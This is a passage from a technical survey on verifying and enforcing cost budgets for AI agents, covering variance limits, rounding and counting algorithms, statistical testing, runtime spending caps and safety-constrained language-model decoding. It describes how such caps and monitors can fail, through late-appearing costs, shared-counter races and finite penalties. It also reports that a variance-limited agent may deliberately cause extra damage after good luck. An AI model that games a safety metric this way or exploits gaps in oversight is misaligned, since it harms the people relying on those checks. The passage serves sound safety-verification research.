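The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, so it can be solved in polynomial time even when costs are written in binary. A second limit, such as one on expected downtime, adds one constraint to the program, whereas a second budget adds another counter to the augmented state.

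Suppose the company wants the maintenance job finished in as few steps as possible, with at most 30,000 dollars of damage on average. An agent that takes only quick steps averages 1.02 steps and 40,800 dollars of damage. An agent that takes only careful steps averages 2.00 steps and 20,000 dollars. In the linear program's solution, the agent takes the quick step with probability 0.32 each time and the careful step otherwise, which averages 1.53 steps and exactly 30,000 dollars of damage.

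A limit on expected cost still allows a small chance of a very large loss. A limit of 30,000 dollars permits a 3 per cent chance of losing a million dollars, or a 0.03 per cent chance of losing 100 million, if the agent otherwise causes no damage. To guarantee through Markov's inequality that at most one run in a million reaches 100,000 dollars, the company would have to set the limit at 10 cents, which rules out almost any useful work. Expected cost does, however, account for the size of a loss, while the cost tail is the same whether the agent exceeds its budget by one dollar or by ten million.

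### Why a limit on variance is hard

Limiting the variance of the total might rule out such extremes, but finding a policy that does so is hard, even though the variance is easy to compute for a fixed policy. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider an agent that takes a fixed number of steps and earns rewards that may be negative. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy has an average total reward of at least $\lambda$ and a variance of at most $v$, even for $v = 0$.

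The proof starts from a list of numbers, such as 3, 5, 6 and 8. A coin toss either ends the run with a total of 0 or sends the agent through a row of states, one for each number, where it must add or subtract that number. The variance is zero only if the second branch also ends at 0, so the agent has to split the list into two parts with equal sums, such as 3 + 8 and 5 + 6. Deciding whether a list has such a split is a form of Subset Sum. The argument also works for non-negative costs if the first branch ends with a total of half the list's sum and the agent chooses whether to add each number in the second.

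This proof relies on numbers with many digits, as the proofs for budgets do. But if the agent must act without knowing its past rewards, the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays NP-hard even when every number is small. The proof of this uses logical formulas made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", all of which must be true. The run either ends at once with a total of 0 or moves to a random clause. There the agent picks one item from the clause, earning 1 for a plain variable or −1 for a negated one, and moves to a state for that variable. It must then earn 1 or −1 once more before the run ends.

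An agent that remembers its first reward can always cancel it, but one that doesn't must respond the same way at "x" whichever clause it came from. Its responses therefore assign each variable a single value, true or false, and the total is always 0 only if that assignment makes every clause true. Removing the running total to simplify an agent thus makes its policies worse and the search for them harder.

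Mannor and Tsitsiklis give pseudo-polynomial algorithms for the case where rewards are whole numbers and the state includes the running total. The averages of the total and of its square are both linear in the frequencies of this augmented model, so one linear program can decide whether some policy has a mean of exactly $\lambda$ and a variance of at most $v$. Requiring a mean of *at least* $\lambda$ is harder, because the variance subtracts the square of the mean and the achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set. They divide the possible means into narrow intervals and solve one linear program for each. The result can be slightly wrong in both the mean and the variance, and reducing these errors takes more computing time. They left open whether a pseudo-polynomial algorithm can find the smallest possible variance exactly, even with no requirement on the mean.

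For runs without a fixed length, *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) studies policies that maximise the average of the total minus $\lambda$ times its variance. Deciding whether the best value reaches a threshold is EXP-hard, even when the agent minimises cost instead. Checking a single budget is known to be in EXP, so replacing it with a variance penalty cannot make the problem easier in the worst case. However, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the policy with the least variance among those with the lowest expected cost.

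### Causing damage after good luck

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also point out that an agent with a variance limit may seek losses after unexpectedly large gains, to bring its total back towards the mean. Similarly, an agent with a variance limit on total damage may cause extra harm after causing less than expected.

Suppose an agent's first step causes either 0 or 10,000 dollars of damage with equal probability, and the agent can choose either amount for its second step. If it always chooses 0, its average total damage is 5,000 dollars. If it chooses 10,000 only when the first step caused no damage, the total is always 10,000 dollars and the variance is zero. A company that required zero variance would get the second policy. If the agent instead minimizes expected cost plus $\lambda$ times the variance, with cost measured in units of 10,000 dollars, the first policy scores $0.5 + 0.25\lambda$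 and the second scores 1, so the agent causes the extra damage if $\lambda$ is above 2.

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, looked for penalties without this flaw. Semi-variance counts only deviations on the bad side of the mean, but they show that, however small the penalty factor is, an agent can still shrink those deviations by making its good outcomes worse, since that moves the mean. The mean absolute deviation, which doesn't square the deviations, avoids the flaw if the factor is at most 1/2. A penalty for results on the wrong side of a fixed threshold also avoids it.

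However, both of these better-behaved measures are PP-hard to compare with a limit, even for a fixed policy and a model without loops. For the fixed threshold, a short calculation shows why. Let $E(B)$ be the average amount by which the total exceeds $B$, counting totals below $B$ as zero. If costs are whole numbers, raising $B$ by 1 lowers the excess by 1 on every run that was over budget and changes no other run, so

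$$E(B) - E(B+1) = \Pr(K > B).$$

For the four purchases, $E(17)$ is 5/16 and $E(18)$ is 3/16, and their difference, 2/16, is the cost tail. A fast way to compute the average excess would therefore also be a fast way to compute the tail.

Variance is a poor definition of catastrophe because it puts no special weight on the budget and counts unusually low damage as a deviation. An agent that always causes exactly a million dollars of damage also has a variance of zero. In verification, variance is mainly useful for bounding the tail of the total under a known policy. If the policy is unknown, a verifier could apply Cantelli's inequality with the largest mean and the largest variance that any policy can produce. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (2024) finds the largest variance by adding the running total to the state up to a calculated bound, then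 solving a quadratic program, so the amount of computation again depends on the size of the numbers.

### Newer algorithms for mean and variance

Recent algorithms use the fact that the variance is the minimum of $\mathbb{E}[(K-y)^2]$ over all numbers $y$, reached when $y$ is the mean. With $y$ fixed, the agent faces an ordinary problem of maximising an average. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, solve that problem, replace $y$ with the mean total under the policy they find, and repeat. The method stops after finitely many rounds at a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve. In their tests, it found the global optimum for investment portfolios and queues, but only local optima for inventory management. The state includes the accumulated reward, so large numbers still produce large models.

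Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, find the global optimum for the variance of the cost per step over an endless run, which is different from the variance of the total. An agent that causes 10,000 dollars of damage on every step has zero variance in its cost per step, however much damage it does in total.

Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can avoid the need to list states. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) estimates how variable each action's results are and subtracts a penalty based on that estimate from the action's estimated value. The variability estimate has a cap, which ensures that the repeated updates have a single solution to converge to. The cap is a drawback for a safety rule because once an action's estimate reaches it, a larger possible loss doesn't increase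 the penalty.

### The worst step, the long-run average and the discounted sum

A specification can also combine step costs without adding them up. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* compares several ways of doing this and, for each, analyzes whether a policy can keep the result within a limit with a given probability.

| What the limit applies to | One limit | Limits on several kinds of cost |
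|---|---|---|
| Largest single step | Polynomial time | Exponential only in the size of the requirements |
| Long-run average | Polynomial time | Polynomial, or exponential only in the size of the requirements |
| Accumulated cost | PSPACE-hard, pseudo-polynomial time | PSPACE-hard, exponential only in the size of the requirements |
| Discounted sum | Pseudo-polynomial time with a margin of error | No known algorithm for the exact question |

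A limit on the cost of the largest single step is easy to verify because it can be expressed as a rule about bad states. If no step may cost more than 50,000 dollars, the engineer routes every step that costs more through a new state and marks that state as bad. The probability of breaking the limit is then the probability of reaching a bad state. The verifier compares each cost with the limit once and never adds costs, so costs with many digits do not make the problem harder. Checking several limits on the same kind of cost also takes polynomial time. For example, an engineer might allow steps above 10,000 dollars in at most 1 per cent of runs and steps above 100,000 dollars in at most one run in ten thousand. When the limits cover several kinds of cost, the known running time depends exponentially on the requirements, and it remains open whether this is necessary.

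The long-run average is easy for a different reason. Every endless run eventually stays in one end component forever. Within that component, a suitable policy achieves the best possible average with probability 1, whatever happened earlier, so the verifier only has to find which end components have a good enough average and how likely the agent is to reach one.

That same property makes the average unsuitable for catastrophes, since a single loss of ten million dollars has no effect on the average of an endless run. With several kinds of cost, the way the limits are defined affects both what the agent can do and how hard the problem is to solve. If each average only has to return to its limit again and again, an agent can spend a long period keeping damage low, then a much longer one keeping downtime low, and so on in turn, with each average far above its limit in between. This version can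 be solved in polynomial time. If each average must eventually stay within its limit, the known algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the requirements.

A discounted sum multiplies the cost of step $j$ by $\lambda^j$, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives the standard linear program for computing its expected value in polynomial time. Deciding whether the sum can meet a limit with a given probability is much harder. Two requirements together can force the sum to equal one exact number, and nobody knows a general method for deciding whether an endless series of choices can produce that number, so it is unknown whether any algorithm can answer every case.

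Allowing a margin of error makes the problem solvable, because late steps add little to the discounted total. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and steps that cost at most 10,000 dollars, everything after the first 1,375 steps adds less than a dollar. The verifier can cut the run off there, round the sums and get a correct answer unless the true value is very close to the limit. Even with the margin of error, the problem is PP-hard for a single limit. Discounting also makes late catastrophes look small. At $\lambda = 0.99$, a loss of ten million dollars on step 1,000 counts as about 430 dollars.

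## Approximate answers by rounding and sampling

Comparing the cost tail with a threshold is hard only if the verifier needs an exact answer. Haase and Kiefer's proof of PP-completeness for a fixed policy without loops uses budgets with hundreds of digits, where a single unit can change the answer. A company with a million-dollar limit doesn't need that precision, and could accept a check that sometimes treats 990,000 dollars of damage as a million, or one that gets the probability wrong by 1 per cent. If the verifier accepts such errors, polynomial-time algorithms exist for many versions of the problem.

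### Rounding every cost up

Choose a unit $d$ and round the cost of each step up to a multiple of $d$. Each cost rises by less than $d$, so if a run has at most $n$ steps, its rounded total $K'$ lies between $K$ and $K + nd$. A run that exceeds the budget still exceeds it after rounding. A run that exceeds it after rounding must really have cost more than $B - nd$. Therefore

$$\Pr(K > B) \;\le\; \Pr(K' > B) \;\le\; \Pr(K > B - nd).$$

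The argument applies to each run separately, so the inequalities hold for every policy and for the largest probabilities over all policies. Rounding leaves zero-cost steps at zero, so $n$ only has to count the steps with nonzero cost.

For the agent that orders four parts on a budget of 10 thousand dollars, rounding to multiples of 2 gives these results:

| Prices | Values (thousand dollars) | Subsets within budget | Probability of staying within budget |
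|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded up | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 7 | 7/16 |
| Exact | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 8 | 8/16 |
| Rounded down | 2, 4, 6, 6 | 10 | 10/16 |

A verifier can safely round up, because doing so never underestimates the probability of exceeding the budget. Here it gives 9/16, when the true value is 8/16. If the rounded-up figure is below the company's threshold, the agent passes. Rounding down gives 6/16 and never overestimates the probability, so it can prove that an agent breaks the rule. If the threshold lies between the two figures, the verifier has to repeat the calculation with a smaller unit. Rounding to the nearest multiple can err in either direction, so it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

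In a model with 1,000 states, at most 1,000 costly steps per run and a budget of a million dollars, rounding each cost up to a multiple of 10 dollars adds less than 10,000 dollars to any total, or 1 per cent of the budget. The budget is then 100,000 units instead of 100 million cents, so the augmented model has about $10^8$ states instead of $10^{11}$. In general, with at most $n$ costly steps per run, an error of a fraction $\epsilon$ of the budget requires $n/\epsilon$ units, regardless of how many digits the costs have.

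If the agent can repeat steps without limit, there is no fixed $n$, but a minimum cost per incident can replace it. Suppose every incident causes at least 10,000 dollars of damage. Rounding each cost up to a multiple of 100 dollars then raises it by less than 1 per cent, so the total also rises by less than 1 per cent, however long the run is.

Even a small rounding error in the total cost can cause a large error in the calculated probability of exceeding the budget. An agent that always takes 995 steps costing 1,001 dollars each causes 995,995 dollars of damage and never exceeds a million-dollar budget. Rounded up to the next multiple of 10 dollars, each step counts as 1,010 dollars and the total as 1,004,950, so the calculated probability of exceeding the budget is 1 when the true probability is 0. Few companies would object to this false alarm, because the agent comes within half a per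 cent of the limit on every run. Rounding up never causes the check to miss a real danger.

An agent's designer has a reason to round costs down instead. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) look for the most useful policy that is certain to stay within a budget. Their algorithm rounds costs down so that it never rules out the best policy, but the policy it finds may exceed the budget by up to a chosen amount $\epsilon$. To prevent this, they first lower the budget by $\epsilon$. The resulting policy stays within the original budget but may be much less useful than the best policy for that budget.

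In tests on runs with two choices per step and random costs, the exact algorithm took about a minute for 15 steps, because the number of possible totals can double with each step. The rounded version, which could exceed the budget by up to 10 per cent, took two seconds for 100 steps.

### Useful policies that rarely exceed the budget

A company may want the most useful policy that exceeds its budget with probability at most $\delta$. Researchers call such a limit a chance constraint. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for this problem. It finds a policy at least as useful as the best one that obeys the limit exactly, but the policy itself satisfies only

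$$\Pr(K > B + \epsilon) \le \delta + \epsilon.$$

The error therefore affects both the budget and the probability, but not the usefulness of the policy.

The algorithm adds the rounded running total and an allowance to the state. The allowance is the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. At each step, the agent chooses an action and an allowance for each possible next state. Suppose its allowance is 0.01 and the next state is quiet with probability 0.9 and risky with probability 0.1. It can choose an allowance of 0.005 for the quiet state and 0.055 for the risky one, because 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.01.

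Finding the most useful way to divide the allowance is as hard as the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. McMahan's algorithm considers the next states one at a time and rounds the allowance used so far to a multiple of a small unit, which limits the number of cases. Rounding errors add up over the states and steps, so with $S$ states and $H$ steps, the unit has to be about $\epsilon/(SH)$.

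The guarantee requires an explicit model, a fixed maximum number of steps and a fixed number of limits. The largest cost must also be at most polynomial in the size of the model. McMahan gives a version without the condition on the largest cost for costs that are never negative, such as damage. The error in that version is a fraction of the budget.

Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm needs these concessions. Even finding any policy that obeys a chance constraint exactly is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu proved that, if costs can be negative and arbitrarily large, finding the most useful policy is NP-hard even when some error in the budget is allowed. McMahan proved that the problem is also NP-hard if the number of limits grows with the model. In the proof, an agent moves through a network and has one limit for each place, which it can meet only by visiting that place. Meeting all the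 limits means finding a route that visits every place exactly once, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Allowing a margin of error doesn't help, because each limit is either fully met or not met at all.

For rare catastrophes, an additive error in the probability is a serious weakness. If the company allows one failure in a million runs, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 would let the agent fail in 1 per cent of runs. An $\epsilon$ of $10^{-7}$ would be small enough, but the bound on the running time contains the factor $1/\epsilon^3$, which would then be $10^{21}$. A verifier who only checks an agent can avoid this problem, because they have no usefulness to maximise and so no allowance to divide. Rounding costs up then introduces an error only in the budget.

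An earlier algorithm is better for safety because its error affects usefulness and not the cost limit, but it doesn't cover chance constraints. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) considers policies that never choose at random. A limit on expected cost often makes random choice worthwhile, as with the maintenance agent that took the quick step with probability 0.32, but a company may prefer an agent whose behaviour it can predict. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. The 2024 algorithm finds one that obeys the limit exactly and is within $\epsilon$ of the best in usefulness, if the rewards are not too large. It records in the state how much useful work the agent still has to do, rounds that number, and looks for the lowest-cost way to do the work.

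This works for limits on expected cost and for limits that must hold with certainty. It cannot work for chance constraints, because even a useless policy that obeys one exactly is hard to find. A company can instead run the 2025 algorithm with stricter limits, $B - \epsilon$ and $\delta - \epsilon$, so that any policy it finds obeys the original limits. The algorithm may then report that no policy exists when one does.

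Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar limit on feasible accuracy for an agent that makes several attempts at a task and is scored only on the best one. Finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal takes time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, but the problem becomes NP-hard if $\epsilon$ must be exponentially small.

### Counting subsets to within 1 per cent

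For a fixed policy without loops, the verifier can keep the exact budget and accept a relative error in the probability. The basic case is estimating how many subsets of a list of numbers sum to at most $B$. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (Gopalan, Klivans and Meka, 2010) gave one of the first two polynomial-time algorithms for this that don't use random numbers.

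Their algorithm merges running totals that leave the agent with nearly the same chance of staying within budget. Consider the purchasing agent with a budget of 10 just before it orders the last part, which costs 7:

| Total so far | Probability of staying within budget |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 |
| 4 to 10 | 1/2 |
| More than 10 | 0 |

Three groups are enough here, and merging the totals in each group causes no error. The algorithm works backwards from the last purchase. At each stage, it starts a new group when the probability has fallen by a small factor. The probability never increases as the total rises, so binary search can find the edge of each group without trying every total.

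With $n$ purchases, any nonzero probability is at least $2^{-n}$, which limits the number of groups. Errors compound from stage to stage, so for an overall error of $\epsilon$, each group should span a factor of about $1 + \epsilon/n$. This gives at most about $0.7n^2/\epsilon$ groups per stage. For 60 parts and an error of 1 per cent, there are at most about 250,000 groups per stage, compared with up to $2^{60}$ different totals.

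Gopalan and colleagues also allow the chance of each cost to depend on a state that changes at random from step to step. A step with several possible costs can be split into yes-or-no items, so their theorem covers any fixed policy without loops. It also covers an agent that can repeat its actions but must stop after a set number of steps, because the state can include the step number. *Counting approximately-shortest paths in directed acyclic graphs* (2013) gives a similar algorithm for counting the routes up to a given length through a loop-free network.

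These algorithms estimate the probability of staying *within* budget. From an estimate of 0.999999 with a 1 per cent error, the verifier would learn nothing about a failure rate of one in a million. The verifier can instead count the costs that the agent avoids. The four parts cost 21 thousand dollars in total, so the agent spends more than 17 thousand exactly when the parts that are out of stock cost at most 3 thousand together. Only two subsets meet this condition, the empty one and the 3-thousand-dollar part alone, so the probability is 2/16. In general, the verifier subtracts each cost from the largest possible cost of that step and uses the result in its place. The probability of exceeding the budget then becomes the probability of staying within a different budget, which the verifier can estimate to within 1 per cent of its own value.

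For these models, comparing the true probability exactly with the threshold is therefore difficult only when the two are extremely close. If the threshold is one in a million and the estimate is 0.9 in a million with an error of at most 1 per cent, the agent passes.

The same grouping works when the agent can choose its actions, as long as the number of steps is limited. It works because the maximum probability of exceeding the budget never falls as the running total grows, and neither averaging over next states nor maximizing over actions increases the relative error. This doesn't contradict the PSPACE-hardness of the exact problem, because the hardness proof depends on probabilities that differ by an exponentially small fraction.

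A polynomial bound doesn't always reduce the work by much. With 1,000 purchases and an error of 1 per cent, the limit is about 70 million groups per stage, not much below the 100 million cents in a million-dollar budget. Newer algorithms are much faster when the purchases are independent and each part is in stock with probability 1/2. Jin, Park and Saha (2026), in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, reduced the time for an algorithm without random numbers to roughly $n^{2.4}/\epsilon^{1.4}$. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time*, gave an algorithm that uses random numbers and takes time of about $n + 1/\epsilon$. Unless the required error is very small, this grows no faster than the time to read the list of prices. Each run is accurate with probability at least 2/3, and the median of several runs is more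 reliable.

### Running the agent and counting failures

Rounding and grouping need a model of the agent's surroundings. A verifier without one can run the agent $n$ times in a test environment and count the runs that break the rule. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many states there are, how many digits the costs have or whether there are loops.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the standard sample size. To estimate a probability to within $\epsilon$, with a chance of at most $\alpha$ of being further off, the verifier needs

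$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\epsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

independent runs. For an error of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, this is 18,445 runs. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. According to *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019), an error of one in a million at 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 3.8 trillion runs. At a thousand runs a second, that would last 120 years.

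The verifier needs far fewer runs to show only that a failure rate is low. If the agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, it completes $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, so after $n$ runs without a failure, the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is at most one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about 3 million. If one of the $n$ runs fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

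A safe agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. At a dollar a run, the test costs 3 million dollars, and if each run lasts ten minutes, it takes three weeks with a thousand copies running at once.

Both definitions of catastrophe require the same number of test runs, because the formulas use only the number of runs and the number of failures, whether a failure means leaking the credentials or exceeding the budget. To show that either probability is below one in a million, the verifier needs 3 million runs without a failure. The credentials rule keeps its advantage only if the verifier has an explicit model, because the verifier can then calculate a probability of one in a million by solving linear equations, without any test runs.

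A bound obtained by sampling also applies only to the policy that the verifier runs. It doesn't cover the worst policy, or the same agent after retraining.

### Making rare failures more common

A rare event is hard to observe in a simulation and its probability is hard to bound, as *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) points out. Importance sampling makes the event more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for the change. The maintenance agent that always takes careful steps exceeds its budget if it is still working after ten of them, which has probability 0.499¹⁰, or 0.00096. Suppose the verifier raises the simulated chance of continuing after each step from 0.499 to 0.9. The agent then exceeds the budget in 35 per cent of runs, and the verifier counts each of these as (0.499/0.9)¹⁰, or 0.0027, of a failure.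 About 190 runs give an estimate with a standard error of 10 per cent of the true probability. Ordinary simulation would need about 104,000 runs for the same precision.

The verifier has to know the original probabilities to make the correction. Badly chosen new probabilities can also make one route to failure more common and another much rarer, in which case the estimate may miss the second route.

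Chen and colleagues use the same idea to count subsets when only a tiny fraction of them fit the budget. They include an item of price $w$ with probability $1/(1+e^{\lambda w})$ instead of 1/2, so expensive items become less likely, and choose $\lambda$ so that the total price fits the budget 40 to 60 per cent of the time. After they correct for the changed probabilities, the quantity they estimate is at least $1/(5n)$, even if the original fraction was exponentially small. They calculate most of this quantity rather than sampling it, because the number of samples would grow with $1/\epsilon^2$.

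Another method, importance splitting, sets a series of levels on the way to a rare event. The verifier saves the runs that reach each level and starts new runs from there, without changing any probabilities. *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016), which is about railway signalling, recommends this method for reducing the number of simulations needed. Suppose the probability of failure is one in a million, and six levels divide the way to failure into stages that each have a probability of 1/10. If every run that reaches a level has the same chance of reaching the next, about 5,400 short runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, give an estimate with a standard error of 10 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million full runs for the same precision.

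With a budget, the damage so far provides natural levels, such as $20,000 and $40,000. For the credentials rule, the verifier has to find warning signs to use as levels, such as a password in a log file that outsiders could read. If the agent can leak the credentials in one step without any warning, there are no levels, and splitting doesn't reduce the number of runs.

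## Keeping an agent within a budget while it acts

Nobody has to compute the cost tail in order to enforce a budget. A program that sits between the agent and its tools can keep one running total and refuse any action whose worst possible cost would take the total above $B$. When the total is $c$, it allows action $a$ only if

$$c + c_{max}(a) \le B.$$

The total starts at 0 and no allowed action can push it past $B$, so it never exceeds $B$. This argument needs no probabilities or list of states, and it holds for every policy. Each check takes one addition and one comparison, however many digits the costs have. Predicting how often an unrestricted system exceeds its budget is PP-hard, but the cap makes that prediction unnecessary because it prevents the system from exceeding the budget.

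With a budget of 100,000 dollars, the cap blocks the maintenance agent from taking a quick step (40,000 dollars) once the damage is above 60,000. It therefore blocks the last step of the worst policy, which is seven careful steps and then a quick one. An agent that always takes careful steps can take ten of them, and the probability that the job is still unfinished afterwards is 0.499¹⁰, or about 0.00096. In that case, the agent stops with the job unfinished, whereas without the cap it would exceed the budget.

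### What the cap needs

The guarantee requires a known upper bound on the cost of each action, prompt knowledge of each action's actual cost, and a harmless action that is always available.

Many actions have no useful upper bound on their cost. Deleting a directory may do no harm, or it may destroy a company's only archive. If the program uses the worst-case cost, it never allows the deletion, but if it uses a typical cost, one bad deletion can exceed the budget.

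Money spent on language-model calls is easier to bound, and companies already cap it. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. The worst cost one user about $2,150. Khan also built a library that reserves a cautious estimate of each call's price before the call runs, and blocks the call if the remaining budget can't cover that estimate. None of 160 test runs on live models exceeded its cap. The default estimate is four to six times the real price, so the library may block a call that the agent could have afforded. A more exact estimate adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. The method gives no guarantee for reasoning models, because providers also bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length does not cover.

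A cap can also fail when costs are discovered late. Suppose an agent misconfigures a company's backups and nobody notices until a disk fails three weeks later. The running total stays at zero in the meantime, so the program goes on allowing risky actions. To prevent this, the program can deduct the worst possible cost from the budget before each action and return the unused part only when the real cost is known. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs language-model agents, does this for computing resources and charges the full maximum if the outcome remains unclear. This precaution limits how often an agent can act when damage is slow to appear. If each action could cause 10,000 dollars of damage that takes three weeks to appear, an agent with a budget of 100,000 dollars can take only ten actions every three weeks.

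Deducting in advance also matters when several helpers share a budget. If 10 dollars remain and two helpers both check the total before either pays, each can start an 8-dollar call. Khan reproduced this error with an unprotected counter, which overspent in all 30 runs. A counter that only one helper could update at a time never overspent in 30 runs. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked as well as the library.

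The cap also fails if refusing an action is itself harmful. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a customer database. Finishing would cost up to 20,000 dollars, undoing the move would cost up to 15,000, and every hour of waiting costs 5,000 in lost business. If only 3,000 dollars of the budget remain, the program refuses both ways out and the waiting breaks the budget anyway. It should have kept enough in reserve for a safe exit:

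$$c + c_{max}(a) + e(a) \le B,$$

where $e(a)$ is the most it could cost to reach a safe stopping point after action $a$. Calculating $e(a)$ requires a model of what can happen next, which the simple cap did not.

### Choosing well under a cap

A cap prevents overspending but does not help the agent spend well. Suppose four repairs come up one after another, and the agent has a budget of 10 (in thousands of dollars):

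| Repair | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 6 |
| Fourth | 7 | 9 |

An agent that accepts every repair that fits its remaining budget does the first two, worth 9 in total. The best choice is the first and the fourth, worth 13. Finding the best choice in general is the knapsack problem. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that finding the most useful policy that never exceeds a budget is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions (accept or skip) and no randomness. They call a budget that must never be exceeded an anytime constraint. Choosing at random does not help, because for every random policy there is a deterministic one that is at least as useful and never costs more.

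With two budgets, finding even one policy that stays within both is NP-hard. Suppose the agent has to carry out repairs costing 3, 5, 6 and 8, and can choose only which of two accounts pays for each. If each account holds 11, the agent has to split the repairs into two groups with equal total cost, as in the proof about variance. If the agent could always do nothing, finding such a policy would be easy, because doing nothing stays within every budget.

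For one budget, McMahan and Zhu add the running total to the state, but they build only the pairs of state and total that the agent can reach safely. They start with the initial state and a total of 0, and from each pair they follow only the actions whose every possible cost keeps the total within the budget. For the four repairs above, this leaves eight possible final totals: 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Some pairs may be dead ends, from which every continuation exceeds the budget, but there are none if an action with zero cost is always available.

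The amount of computation is proportional to the number of different cost totals. With $H$ steps and costs of $k$ binary digits, there are at most $H \cdot 2^{k+1}$ totals, or 204,800 for 100 steps and ten digits. The algorithm therefore takes polynomial time if the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the model's size. Costs with more digits need to be rounded, and the budget lowered slightly to make up for the error. In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random knapsack problems of up to 50 steps, these changes made the policy only a little less useful, even in the worst of ten trials.

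### The remaining budget as an input

Reinforcement learning replaces the table of states with a neural network that learns from trial runs. If the network does not receive the running total, it has to act the same way with a full budget as with an almost empty one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give it the remaining budget $z$ as an extra input. It starts at $B$ and falls by the safety cost of each step. They also change what the agent minimises:

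$$\tilde{c} = \begin{cases} \text{the ordinary task cost} & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ \infty & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget then has an infinite expected cost. If some policy has a finite expected cost, the best policy must stay within the budget with probability 1 ("almost surely"). Both changes affect only the environment, so engineers can combine them with any standard learning algorithm.

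Sootla and colleagues tested three such algorithms on swinging up a pendulum with a budget of 30. They trained each algorithm five times and ran each policy 100 times, and every run stayed within the budget. A simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe area was harder to control, and a few of its runs exceeded the budget. When they removed the remaining budget from the agent's inputs in a double-pendulum task, the agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse.

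The theorem describes the exact best policy under an infinite penalty. Computers can't learn from infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues used a finite penalty $n$ in their experiments, and the learned policies weren't exactly optimal. A finite penalty makes some risks worthwhile. If exceeding the budget adds 10,000 to the cost of a run and a gamble saves 1, the gamble is worthwhile whenever it breaks the budget less than once in 10,000 tries. To deter the same gamble when the risk is one in a million, the total penalty would have to be above a million. But in their tests, penalties of 10,000 or more per step produced more runs with extreme costs than a penalty of 100 did. They attribute this to numerical problems. The tests also fall far short of showing that the agent "almost surely" stays within its budget, since 500 runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the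 failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. Nothing in the method keeps the agent within its budget while it is still learning.

The usual alternative is to train under a limit on expected cost. The Lagrangian method adds the safety cost, multiplied by a number $\lambda$, to the task cost. It raises $\lambda$ while the average safety cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. In the double-pendulum task, agents trained this way met the limit on average, but their safety cost was low from some starting positions and high from others. Some of their runs resembled those of an agent trained with no limit.

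A related weakness is that a limit on expected cost that applies only at the start lets the agent enter a very dangerous situation, as long as this happens rarely. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) instead limits the expected future cost after every possible history, with a separate limit for each state. Under this rule, finding even an approximately optimal policy that ignores the past is NP-hard. If the policy may use the past, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one that comes as close as desired to the best reward and to meeting the limits. The agent carries a target for its future reward and future cost and updates it at each step, so the algorithm doesn't need to store an instruction for every history.

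This rule does not replace a budget, because it doesn't count costs the agent has already incurred. A $10,000 limit on expected future damage applies equally to an agent that has caused no damage and to one that has caused $900,000 in damage.

### Writing text within a safety budget

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Sauté construction to a language model's answers. Each new token is an action, and a separate model assigns it a cost for harmfulness. The state consists of the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget. The paper's method, InferenceGuard, repeatedly generates several continuations and keeps the most promising, without retraining the language model. A small network uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget, and InferenceGuard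 gives a large penalty to continuations predicted to exceed it.

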